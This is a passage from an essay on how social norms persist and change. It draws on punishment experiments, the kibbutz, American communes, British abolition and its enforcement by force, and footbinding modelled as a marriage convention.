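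These averages combine groups that favoured different institutions. In four of the 11 groups everyone ended up under a judge, and in six at least two thirds chose peer punishment. The two institutions worked about equally well, so which one a group adopted may have depended on little more than where its first members went. This fits Nozick's idea of a filter, which can remove bad candidates and still leave several good ones.

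A player could type "20" as a request but could not explain why. Fehr and Williams also cite an earlier experiment in which such requests had no effect when nobody could punish. The requests probably helped players coordinate more than they persuaded anyone, because players learned from them what others expected and would punish. When Fehr and Williams removed the request, peer punishment became less efficient for about 12 periods, and its long-run share fell to around 30 per cent. The judges did nearly as well without the request as with it.

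Some of the success came from the people who had joined. The more cooperative players moved first into the two institutions that did best. To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the people, Fehr and Williams assigned another 128 players to institutions, copying the moves the first 128 had chosen. The judge still raised cooperation, but it took considerably longer. This makes it harder to learn from experiments in living, because a community of enthusiasts can flourish under rules that would serve other people badly, and observers may credit its success to the rules.

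### Punishment can stabilise anything

The players who moved to the sanctioning institutions used their new power to enforce cooperation, but they could have enforced something else. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, that punishment can sustain other behaviour as well as cooperation, which is worrying because that behaviour could be harmful.

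Boyd and Richerson set out to explain why people punish at all. Punishing takes effort, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish (Henrich and Boyd 2001). One solution is for people to punish anyone who fails to punish. Once most people do this, it is in each person's interest to follow the rule and enforce it, whatever the rule is.

In a hypothetical village, everyone must wear an uncomfortable hat, which costs each person 2 a year. The neighbours fine anyone who goes bareheaded 10, and they also fine anyone who fails to report a bareheaded neighbour 10. Reporting costs only 1, so nobody gains by taking off the hat or by ignoring a neighbour who has. Since everyone complies, enforcement costs almost nothing. The villagers could all dislike the hats, and each would still have a good reason to wear one, but only because of the punishment, since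 the rule itself has nothing in its favour.

The theory depends on people punishing those who fail to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* objects that real people may not do so, and that the conclusion that punishment can stabilise anything is premature. The objection weakens this general claim more than the worry behind it, because people do shun the friends of outcasts and accuse the lenient of complicity, and a norm needs only enough enforcement to make breaking it worse for people than keeping it.

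Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that people also punish cooperators. They ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some cities players punished almost nobody except low contributors, but in others they punished those who had contributed as much as they had, or more, as harshly as they punished free riders. Revenge is a likely explanation, since a free rider who has just lost tokens may suspect that the most generous members of the group were responsible.

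The results varied widely between cities. Average contributions in Melbourne rose from 4.9 tokens out of 20 without punishment to 14.1 with it, while in Athens they fell from 6.4 to 5.7. Punishment raised cooperation in 11 of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The more a city's players punished cooperators, the less they contributed (rank correlation −0.90). Such punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people said that tax evasion or fare dodging could be justified. The players were all students, so the figures are weak evidence about Athenians or Australians in general.

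No player in these groups of four could leave, whereas everyone in the migration experiments could. This difference may matter a great deal. In the village of hats, somebody who expects to live another 30 years would lose 60 by staying, so they would do better to leave if they would lose only 40 by moving to a hatless village. Punishment can still sustain a bad rule when people are free to move, but only until the rule is bad enough that they do better to leave. A little evidence suggests that being free to leave helps in practice. Players in Istanbul were among the less cooperative when Herrmann and colleagues tested them, yet Lo Iacono and colleagues mention a later study in Turkey in which players who could choose their institution behaved much like those in the original German experiment. The designs of these studies differed too much for this to be more than weak evidence.

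*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* makes the same point on a larger scale. Punishment can sustain many different norms, and competition between groups then favours the more beneficial ones. Groups can compete without violence, since people can imitate or join groups they admire. However, competition favours norms that help a group compete, and these may not benefit every member.

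All this evidence about punishment comes from models and laboratories. In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but argues that ethnographic studies and the history of common lands do not show people relying on it in the same way. To study choices with higher stakes than tokens, we have to look at communities where people spent their lives.

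### The kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members originally owned everything in common and shared their income equally. According to *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-Off* (Abramitzky, 2011), settlers established the first one near the Sea of Galilee in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. The founders hoped to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about himself. Members had no use for cash and ate in communal dining halls, and in most kibbutzim their children slept in separate children's houses.

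Ran Abramitzky, an economist at Stanford, began with the reasons equal sharing in the kibbutz should have failed. The most able members would leave because they could earn more elsewhere, and the least able people would want to join because they would receive more than they produced. Anyone who stayed could also work less without earning less. Yet when he published his article, about 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim. Another economist, David Autor, quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, calls the kibbutz "almost like a laboratory for learning about incentives".

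The kibbutzim had several ways of coping. They put applicants through a trial period. They were small, so everyone knew who was lazy, and gossip did the work that tokens did in the experiments. For much of the twentieth century they also offered a good life, with a standard of living that many observers considered higher than the national average. And they made leaving expensive, because a member who left could not take a share of the common property. Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, describes a kibbutz's wealth as a lock-in device, meaning that it increases the value of staying. (This is a narrower use of the word than lock-in of a whole society's values.)

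In the 1980s a debt crisis removed much of that wealth. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily when inflation was high, and they could not repay their debts after the government brought inflation down and real interest rates rose. Many members left. The crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, and Abramitzky used this difference to find out what had kept members from leaving. He found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and stayed more equal.

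This can happen without anyone changing his mind about equality. Suppose five members of a kibbutz produce 150, 130, 110, 90 and 70, and each could earn the same amount in the city. Equal sharing gives each of them 110, and the swimming pool, the dining hall and the company of friends are worth another 45 to each. The most productive member stays because 155 at home is more than 150 in the city. If the crisis reduces those benefits to 25, staying is worth only 135 to him, and he leaves. The average then falls to 100, so staying is worth 125 to the member who produces 130, and he leaves as well. The remaining three each receive 90, and the most productive of them stays because 115 is still more than 110.

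The kibbutz could have kept all five members by sharing less. If each member keeps half of what he produces and the rest is pooled and divided equally, the most productive receives 130 in pay and 25 in other benefits, which is enough to keep him. The least productive receives 90, the same as he would have got under full equality after the other two had left. The members in between do better than they would have done. So even a committed egalitarian might vote for unequal pay once equal pay had started to drive people away.

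Over the following years most kibbutzim moved towards unequal pay. Some made small adjustments, while others changed so much that they resembled ordinary neighbourhoods with higher local taxes. They generally kept a safety net for low-earning members. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalist Kibbutz or from Marx to Rawls* (2011) discusses a study by Abramitzky and Victor Lavy, who found that pupils did better in their school-leaving examinations once their kibbutz began paying people according to what they earned. According to the post, the general lesson that incentives matter holds, but the size of the effect probably would not carry over to other countries.

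### Reasons or pay?

The history of the kibbutz partly supports the conclusion that people tried equality, found that it was worse, and gave it up. The founders expected communal life to change human motives, but the pupils' results suggest that it had not done so completely. People who had grown up with equal sharing studied harder once doing so could raise their earnings. That would be a reason to doubt one of the claims the founders relied on even if nobody had left.

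But the departures themselves are weak evidence about the merits of equality. A talented member who leaves for a higher salary has a good reason to go, but this does not show that equal sharing is a bad rule, since a less talented neighbour could cite the same rule and the same salaries as a reason to stay. The debt crisis gives a better test. If members had been leaving because they had become convinced that equality was wrong, the rate of departure should not have depended much on how deeply their own kibbutz was in debt, but it did. Abramitzky also found that ideology helped to preserve equality, so convictions mattered too, but the change in kibbutz finances altered the outcome even though the arguments about equality stayed much the same.

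A more serious problem is that equal sharing works partly as insurance. Young people who do not yet know whether they will be able, healthy or lucky may all prefer to share whatever they turn out to earn. Ten years later the lucky ones know who they are, and if they can leave freely, the insurance collapses. Free exit can therefore remove a norm that everyone endorsed in advance for good reasons. The difficulty of leaving preserved the hat norm in the imaginary village, but it also preserved the insurance in the kibbutz. Making it easy to leave does not always help good norms win, because some of them depend on people staying after they have stopped benefiting.

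An egalitarian may also object to treating the threat of departure as a reason for unequal pay. The philosopher G. A. Cohen compared talented people who justify their high pay this way to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, so the parents should pay him. The comparison is unfair to the people who left the kibbutz, because they owed it much less than a kidnapper owes a family. But Cohen is right that the argument sounds different depending on who makes it. The members who remain can say, "We should pay the engineer more, because otherwise he will leave and we will all be poorer." If the engineer says it himself, his neighbours can ask why he would leave, and he then has to defend his own view of equality.

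So pay seems to have influenced how far each kibbutz took its reforms, and when, more than argument did. Argument still played a part in what the kibbutzim chose next, because they had to debate and vote on their reforms. They could have dropped the safety net along with equal pay, but they kept it.

### Communes that lasted

If wealth and conviction both helped keep members in the kibbutz, communities with stronger convictions should last longer. Richard Sosis, an anthropologist, tested this in 2000 with records of 200 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. After 20 years, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

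Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) then looked at 83 communes in more detail and counted the demands each had made of its members. Some communes banned alcohol, tobacco or meat, some controlled clothing or letters to outsiders, and some required celibacy. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but there was no such pattern among the secular ones.

The pattern has at least two explanations. Heavy demands may keep out people who only want free meals, so those who join can trust one another. This would resemble the sorting in the Zurich experiment, where cooperative players found one another and did well. But heavy demands may also make it harder to leave. Somebody who has spent ten years without property, outside friends or conventional clothes has less to go back to, and somebody who believes that God requires him to stay would lose something by leaving that no other community could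 make up for. In the notation above, the demands may raise v by improving the company, raise e by making it harder to leave, or lower u by making members unfit for life elsewhere. Each of these helps a commune survive longer, but only the first counts in its favour.

The 39 per cent figure shows at most that religious norms help communes last. Mill wanted to know which ways of life are good for the people who live them, and a commune could last a century without being good for its members. A short-lived commune may still have been worthwhile, since a group of friends might live together happily for five years and then part because they want to do something else.

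The figures do show that secular idealists often left, even when their arguments had persuaded them to give up their homes and join. In the model from the opening section, a strong initial r did not keep up with s. The kibbutzim did much better than the American secular communes, most of which collapsed within a few years, but they also had land, the support of a national movement, and eventually a friendly state. It is hard to say how much of their survival came from the ideal.

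### People who cannot leave

Even a filter that worked perfectly for adults with money and marketable skills would work less well for everyone else, because a right to leave one community does not include a right to enter another. In Nozick's model, a community of self-interested people admits a newcomer only if he contributes at least as much as he takes, so the people who most need a better community have the fewest to choose from. A 30-year-old engineer could leave an indebted kibbutz for Tel Aviv, but a 70-year-old who had worked on the kibbutz all his life and never owned anything could not realistically do the same.

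The engineer's departure may also make life worse for the old man in a less obvious way. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from staying to complain, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality and could argue for it best are often the first to go. When productive members left the kibbutzim Abramitzky studied, those communities lost their skills and probably some of the pressure for reform. But the threat of further departures also gave those who remained a reason to listen.

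Communities can also decide what members lose by leaving. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada heard a claim by former members of a Hutterite colony, a religious community that holds all its property in common. The colony had expelled them after they joined another church, and they asked for a share of the assets they had spent years helping to build. The court refused because they had agreed to the colony's rules. A defender of Nozick can reply that a colony that had to pay everyone who left might not survive, and the remaining members would then lose the life they had chosen. This is a fair point, and the kibbutzim could have made it too. It means that some communities can exist only if leaving them is expensive, so a framework that values both a variety of communities and the freedom to leave them has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

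Children are the hardest case, because they have not chosen the community and cannot choose another. Nozick says somebody must make sure that children know about the range of alternatives in the world, and he recognises that parents may see this knowledge as a danger to their children, but he does not say who should have the last word. If parents have it, they can raise a child who is legally free to leave at 18 but knows of nowhere to go. Giving it to the state would let the state decide what every community must teach, so communities would no longer be left to themselves.

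The United States Supreme Court decided such a case in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). It allowed Amish parents, who belong to a Christian community that avoids much modern technology, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the court had considered the parents' religious interests without asking most of the children what they wanted. He thought a child who wished to become a pianist or an astronaut might have to break with the Amish tradition, and should have a chance to be heard before her parents closed off that future. His proposal would not help a child who was too young to have an opinion or had learned to want only what her parents wanted, but it would give an older child a say before she is able to leave.

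The kibbutz had its own version of this problem in the children's houses. Many parents, especially mothers, disliked them, and from the 1970s onwards one kibbutz after another voted to let the children sleep at home. By the end of the 1990s the practice of sleeping in the children's houses had ended. Parents who might have left over it could stay and win the vote, but the children who slept in the houses had no vote.

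## The abolition of slavery: argument, pressure and empire

Unlike an unhappy kibbutz member, an enslaved field worker in Jamaica could neither leave nor vote. If she ran away, her owner could send hunters to bring her back. Good reasons could therefore end slavery only if they persuaded people who were not enslaved.

According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, and 10 to 15 per cent of them died on the voyage. British ships carried just over half of the trade between 1791 and 1805. Thirty years later Britain had abolished its slave trade, passed an act to free the slaves in its Caribbean colonies, and sent its navy after other countries' slave ships.

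### How Britain gave up slavery

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) finds that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong because it violated a basic right to liberty. Yet people accepted this argument without changing what they did, and hardly anyone campaigned against slavery before the 1780s.

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. They did not yet campaign against slavery itself, because Parliament could plainly regulate British shipping, whereas freeing slaves would mean taking what the law regarded as the planters' property. They also hoped that planters would treat enslaved people better if they could not buy replacements.

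The committee relied heavily on petitions. More than 10,000 people signed one in Manchester in the winter of 1787–88, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Kaufmann and Pape report that 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade in 1789 even though they expected abolition to reduce their exports to Africa.

Women could not vote and rarely signed these early petitions, but they could stop buying sugar. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by giving it up for 21 months. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's travelling investigator, estimated that 300,000 people joined the boycott. It probably did the planters little harm, since sugar prices were rising for other reasons, but it gave people with no political rights a way to take part in the campaign.

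Prices were rising because enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, had revolted in August 1791. Over the next 12 years they defeated their owners, a British invasion and an army that Napoleon sent to restore slavery, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. The revolt and the war with revolutionary France frightened the British upper classes, and abolition stalled. In 1806 the campaigners got round this by presenting a bill against supplying slaves to foreign and newly captured colonies as a war measure. The following year Parliament abolished the whole British slave trade, after the Commons voted 283 to 16 in favour.

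Slavery continued, and conditions on the plantations did not improve as the campaigners had hoped. Around Christmas 1831, up to 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work or took up arms, led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon. The colonial authorities crushed the rising within weeks and executed more than 300 people. White colonists also turned on the Baptist and Methodist missionaries and burned their chapels. Haigh (2020) examines how these events affected British opinion about slavery. The missionaries' churches were strongly represented in the campaign. In 1833, a Parliament chosen by a larger electorate received over 5,000 petitions with more than a million signatures.

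The act of 1833 covered about 800,000 people but did not free most of them at once. From August 1834 they had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for most of the week, until further protest ended the arrangement in 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, or about £25 for each person they had held. Kaufmann and Pape report that officials expected this to require a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years. History Today notes that the freed people received no compensation.

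### Why slaveholders were hard to persuade

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about his work at the time. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opened her 2014 Lindley Lecture with his story, and the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells it.

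Anderson argues that having power over people distorts moral reasoning about them, even when that reasoning is sincere. A slaveholder does not have to answer to his slaves. He can punish anyone who complains, so he hears few complaints and may take silence for contentment. He is also used to getting what he wants, which makes it easy to believe that he has a right to it.

In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson asks why the arguments of white American abolitionists had so little effect on slaveholders. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and reply that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master, as he tried to be. He could agree that all people are equal before God but deny that this had any bearing on the law. Asking him to imagine himself in a slave's place did not help much if he thought Africans were unfit for freedom. Nor did asking him to make his beliefs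 consistent, because the Bible seemed to permit slavery and many abolitionists shared some of his racism.

*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder and Baptist minister in South Carolina who edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook's case against slavery and found he could not refute it without rejecting his republican principles, but he continued to justify slavery. He eventually became an abolitionist and freed people he had owned. Argument could therefore help persuade a slaveholder, but very few slaveholders followed Brisbane's example.

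Anderson thinks organised contention works better. Petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and revolts force the powerful to answer people they had been able to ignore. They can also supply evidence, since an owner who believes his slaves are content has to explain why thousands have stopped work.

The results of emancipation also provided evidence. Planters had predicted that freed people would not work without the whip. In Jamaica many left the plantations to farm their own plots, and sugar output fell by about half. The planters took this as proof that they had been right, but the freed people were still working, now for themselves. Mill thought people needed discussion to work out what a trial had shown, and here the conclusion depended on who took part. Anderson finds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of free labour and ended up freer than many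 white abolitionists' principles would have left them. She thinks this also corrected white people's racist beliefs, though very incompletely. History Today cites the historian Hilary Beckles's view that British forces killed more black people suppressing Caribbean revolts in the 50 years after 1838 than in the 50 years before.

The British campaign supports Anderson's claim about slaveholders. Most planters were never persuaded, so Parliament outvoted them and paid them compensation. But hundreds of thousands of people in places like Manchester, who owned no slaves, responded to argument and testimony. Her theory can accommodate this, because they had no power over slaves to distort their judgment. Argument can therefore do a lot to bring about reform if it reaches enough bystanders. Resistance by the victims also cannot be necessary for every moral reform, since Parliament passed a law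 against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and cattle cannot campaign for themselves.

### Morality as a weapon

In *The Perpetual Struggle* (2022), Buchanan gives conflict an even larger role. He describes a continuing contest between hierarchs, who hold unequal power over others, and resisters, who try to limit it. Each side needs people to cooperate, and moral ideas help to hold a coalition together. A king who claims that God appointed him can rule with fewer soldiers, while rebels who call him a tyrant can recruit people with no personal grievance. When one side finds a better justification, the other has to answer it, and the exchange produces new moral ideas much as an arms race produces new weapons. In this account, cultural evolution selects strategies of moral argument, and although the people involved act deliberately, nobody plans the overall result.

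Buchanan's example of natural rights shows how such an idea can be used beyond its original purpose. John Locke used the idea of natural rights in the seventeenth century against the claims of kings, and he and many others had men like themselves in mind. But a right that belongs to all rational beings is hard to reserve for white men without making an arbitrary exception. British and American abolitionists later used the same idea to persuade free people to act on behalf of slaves. Buchanan adds that the rebels in Saint-Domingue concluded that the French Declaration of the Rights of Man applied to them too. He also suggests, though he calls the comparison highly speculative, that Spartacus's revolt against Rome might have gone better if such an idea had united his followers.

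The theory of rights probably did less to cause the 1791 revolt in Saint-Domingue than to shape what the rebels could demand and which outsiders would support them. Some leaders of the revolt said they were fighting for the king of France, and people enslaved on sugar plantations did not need a theory of rights to want to escape.

Buchanan thinks these ideas spread at least partly because they help one side to win, even when the people using them are sincere, and he denies that they come from disinterested reasoning. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that good reasons decide the outcome, because bad ideas can be useful too, as the divine right of kings was for centuries. But usefulness and merit can overlap. Natural rights were useful to the abolitionists partly because their opponents already claimed such rights for themselves and could not easily explain why Africans should lack them.

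Some of the revolts influenced Britain indirectly, by giving bystanders there something to reason about. Animal Charity Evaluators, a charity that has studied abolition for lessons about campaigning, reports a consensus among historians that the threat of slave revolts played no major part in the 1807 decision. Opponents of abolition invoked the threat far more than its supporters did. But Burnard, in *Slavery and the Enlightenment in Jamaica and the British Empire, 1760–1772*, argues that the planters' horrific repression of rebels after Tacky's Rebellion in Jamaica in 1760 shocked humanitarian readers in Britain and helped to bring abolitionism into the mainstream.

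In the *Introduction* to his 2025 book *Ideology and Revolution*, Buchanan calls this struggle one driver of social change among several and finds no good reason to think that improvement is inevitable.

### Did abolition pay?

The historian Eric Williams thought that the moral campaign mattered much less than economic interests. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry. He thought that by the time of abolition the sugar colonies were in decline and manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer had any use for them. If Williams is right, Anderson and Buchanan are describing how people talked while economic interests decided the result.

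Seymour Drescher answered Williams in *Econocide* (1977), whose title implies that Britain killed a profitable business. Kaufmann and Pape, who regard the decline thesis as discredited, give figures that support Drescher. In 1805–06 the British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, and their share was rising. Over the 35 years after Britain abolished the slave trade, the colonies' output fell by nearly a quarter while that of competing slave economies more than tripled. *The Effects on Europe of the Slave Trade or British Imperialism* also disputes the first part of Williams's argument, arguing that the slave trade was too small a part of British trade to have caused the country's prosperity.

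Industry at home did not require freedom in the colonies either. Christianity Today's *Free to Do What?*, a review of Drescher's work, reports his point that Europeans could easily combine capitalism and slavery by reserving free labour for Europe. Drescher also compared Britain with the Netherlands, which was rich, commercial and Protestant but never had a comparable mass movement. The Dutch gave up their slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. So a similar economy did not lead to early emancipation where there was no large campaign.

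But economic change may have affected who had the power to act on their beliefs. Kaufmann and Pape trace the core of the movement to Protestant Dissenters, such as Baptists and Methodists, whose churches grew along with the urban middle class. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of the adult population in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. They succeeded because elections and parliamentary majorities were often close, so politicians needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape call this exchange of political favours a "saintly logroll". This fits Cofnas's view in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020) that the balance of power among competing factions largely determines which norms prevail.

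Kaufmann and Pape also doubt that the campaigners acted mainly out of concern for all humanity. The Dissenters thought God would punish England for several connected evils, including slavery, a corrupt aristocracy and a corrupt established church. This makes their motives less purely altruistic, but moral reasons are still part of the explanation, since they expected God to punish slavery because they thought it was wrong. Most Britons already accepted the general argument for liberty, and religious fear and hostility to the aristocracy helped move some of them to act on it.

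In the earlier model's notation, r had been positive for decades, and abolition succeeded when s stopped working against it in Parliament. A well-organised minority with different convictions could have used the same close elections for another cause, so the arguments influenced which cause benefited.

### Could it have failed to happen?

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was not inevitable. He drew on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who discusses his view on a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. People in many slaveholding societies had questioned slavery, and slaves had often attacked it, but no lasting campaign to abolish it succeeded before the British one. If abolition had been bound to happen, one would expect several independent movements, so that another could have taken over if one had failed.

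In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown also traces the timing of the late-1780s campaign to circumstances that the American Revolution created. Britons and Americans had spent years accusing each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and the defeated British had a reputation to repair. Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code*, discussed in The New York Review of Books, likewise attributes abolition to a change in what people considered honourable. These explanations depend on prestige as well as argument, but nobody could have won honour by opposing the slave trade unless others already thought the trade shameful.

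The count of independent movements is weaker evidence than it looks. Once Britain had acted, campaigners elsewhere could copy or appeal to its example, so we cannot observe how many movements would have arisen without it. Newspapers, voluntary associations and elected legislatures, which earlier societies lacked, may also have made such a campaign likely sooner or later. Haitians ended slavery in their country by a different route, although they too drew on ideas circulating around the Atlantic.

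Still, there is little evidence that economic development alone would have ended slavery. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both industrial powers, used forced labour on a vast scale. Reforms were also sometimes reversed. The Chinese ruler Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9 and withdrew the ban three years later, and Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after the revolutionary government had abolished it. Some kind of antislavery movement seems likely to have emerged in a world of newspapers and parliaments, but its success in the nineteenth century was much less certain. Abolition is therefore poor evidence that better norms win automatically, even if arguments helped to decide this case.

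### Spreading the ban by force

After Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, British campaigners expected other countries to follow. Most either did not, or banned the trade in law but let it continue. According to Kaufmann and Pape, traders still shipped an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Britain had adopted the better norm and, as a result, lost its markets to competing countries.

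The British government responded with a naval squadron off West Africa and a network of treaties. Some treaties let each country search the other's ships and set up courts, with judges from both countries, to decide whether to free the people on board. Boston Review describes the treaties as central to suppressing the trade and rejects the theory that it died out naturally as industry grew. But a captain could often avoid a search by flying the flag of a country that had not signed. Over about half a century the squadron freed roughly 150,000 people, a small fraction of the number shipped.

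Britain then turned to open coercion. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it extended this to Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade that year, and the number of enslaved Africans taken there fell from over 50,000 a year in the late 1840s to fewer than 1,000 in 1852. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the elimination of the Atlantic slave trade to direct British efforts.

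They estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and roughly 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national product in untied aid between 1975 and 1996. The naval, diplomatic and legal work cost only about 0.05 per cent a year. Most of the total is business that Britain gave up, including the slave trade itself (0.55 per cent) and exports to its own Caribbean colonies (0.54 per cent). The estimate therefore depends on what Britain would have earned if it had gone on enslaving people, which is hard to know. It is also odd to call giving up those earnings a sacrifice. Still, the estimate is good evidence that suppression was not a disguised way of making money. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the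 patrols, which found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping them.

British consumers were less steadfast. From 1835 to 1846, higher duties on foreign sugar cost them over £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament voted to equalise the duties, which made sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil cheaper. British shoppers helped to make the slave trade profitable while Britain was still paying for warships to stop it.

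### From suppression to empire

In 1851 the British navy attacked Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, and drove out its ruler, Kosoko, who had refused to sign a treaty against the slave trade. The British installed his uncle and rival Akitoye, who signed one. Ten years later, with a warship in the harbour, they pressed Akitoye's son and successor, Dosunmu, to hand over the town. The official grounds for annexation included ending the slave trade for good, but Lagos was also a valuable port for palm oil. Kaufmann and Pape call Lagos the first of the West African stations with significant economic potential and argue that nobody in 1860 could have foreseen how useful such stations would later be in colonising Africa. That may be true of the whole chain of stations, but British merchants in Lagos already had reasons to want British rule.

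By the 1880s European governments were citing slavery as a reason to conquer. Because this reason had become respectable, they could use it whether or not they meant to free anybody. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, which set rules for claiming African territory, they promised to help suppress slavery. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule over the Congo as a campaign against slave traders, and his agents then forced Congolese villagers to collect rubber under threat of mutilation and death. Britain, which had attacked Lagos over the slave trade, let slavery remain legal in the interior of its own colony of Sierra Leone until 1928.

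*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises the use of the campaign as a model for modern interventions and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. Kaufmann and Pape are more favourable to the campaign, but even they say the abolitionists' programme is better described as "cultural imperialism" than as concern for others on their own terms. Many abolitionists wanted to make Africans Christian and commercial as well as free.

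### Does a norm imposed by force count?

The history of suppressing the slave trade seems to count against decentralised selection. When each country decided for itself whether to ban the trade, it went on for decades, and the country that gave it up lost markets to those that did not. It took the British navy, the world's strongest, to reverse this. Britain happened to oppose the trade by then, but in the previous century the same navy had protected British slave ships. A process that depends on the most powerful state having good values does not ensure that good values will prevail.

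The opposite answer is that a captain who stopped a slave ship was not interfering with free choice between norms, because the trade had already taken that choice away from the people on board. They had not chosen slavery, could not leave, and would have welcomed help. Mill opposed forcing the Mormons to be civilised only on condition that they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave, and slave traders met neither condition. Nozick's framework also needs somebody to stop communities from holding people by force. Nobody had imposed abolition on Britain from outside, since British campaigners had won a long public contest over it, although the enslaved people had no vote.

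The second answer justifies the patrols but does not refute the first. If force was necessary to give captives a choice, then separate choices by governments did not select the better norm unaided. The second answer also cannot justify the annexation of Lagos. Stopping a slave ship returned some control to the people on board, though they often ended up far from home, in Sierra Leone or as indentured labourers in the Caribbean. Annexation put the town under British rulers whom its people had not chosen and could not remove, and who could then impose whatever else they liked.

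After the force ended, the African countries that became independent in the twentieth century could have legalised slavery again, as Napoleon had done, and they did not. Illegal slavery persists, and governments that depend on trade and diplomacy have reasons besides conviction to keep the bans. But the norm against slavery was never foreign to many of their citizens, because traders had captured their ancestors.

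## Footbinding and female genital cutting: how harmful norms persist and end

Footbinding is harder to explain than slavery, which slaveholders defended because they profited from it. In China, mothers or grandmothers usually bound the girls' feet, even though they remembered the pain. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought the custom useless but followed it for the sake of a proper marriage.

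Binding usually began when a girl was six to eight. A woman bent the girl's four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night until it was bowed and about four inches long. The binding hurt badly for years and could cause ulcers, gangrene and paralysis. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, 2017) also describes milder forms that only narrowed the foot.

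The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that footbinding was a convention, a practice each person has reason to follow only because enough others do. If he is right, families could have wanted to stop but been unable to do so one at a time.

### Why nobody stops alone

Suppose every family in a county has sons and daughters to marry off. Some families leave their daughters' feet natural and accept brides with natural feet. The rest bind their daughters' feet and accept only brides with bound feet. The invented numbers below show how well a daughter's marriage turns out for her family.

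| | The other family accepts natural feet | The other family demands bound feet |
|---|---|---|
| Natural feet | 5 | 0 |
| Bound feet | 4 | 3 |

A family does best if its daughter has natural feet and still marries, because she is healthier and can do more kinds of work. It does worst if she has natural feet and nobody will marry her. A girl with bound feet can marry into a family whether or not it accepts natural feet, but she does slightly better in one that does, because her in-laws won't judge her by how small her feet are.

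If families meet at random and a share q of them accept natural feet, then natural feet are worth 5q on average, while bound feet are worth 4q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + q. Natural feet are the better choice when

5q > 3 + q, or q > 3/4

When everyone binds, each family gets 3, and a family that stops alone gets 0. When nobody binds, each family gets 5, and a family that starts alone gets 4. Both situations are stable, so a county could stay in the worse one for centuries even if every family would vote to leave it. Unlike the rule about hats in the earlier example, this norm needs no punishment, because a family that stops binding already loses out when neighbours choose another bride.

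People can remain stuck in a norm even when they know that their neighbours also want to abandon it. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes a laboratory experiment in which most players came to prefer a new norm, and everybody knew how preferences were changing. Groups still got stuck in the old norm because nobody wanted to lose out by moving too early.

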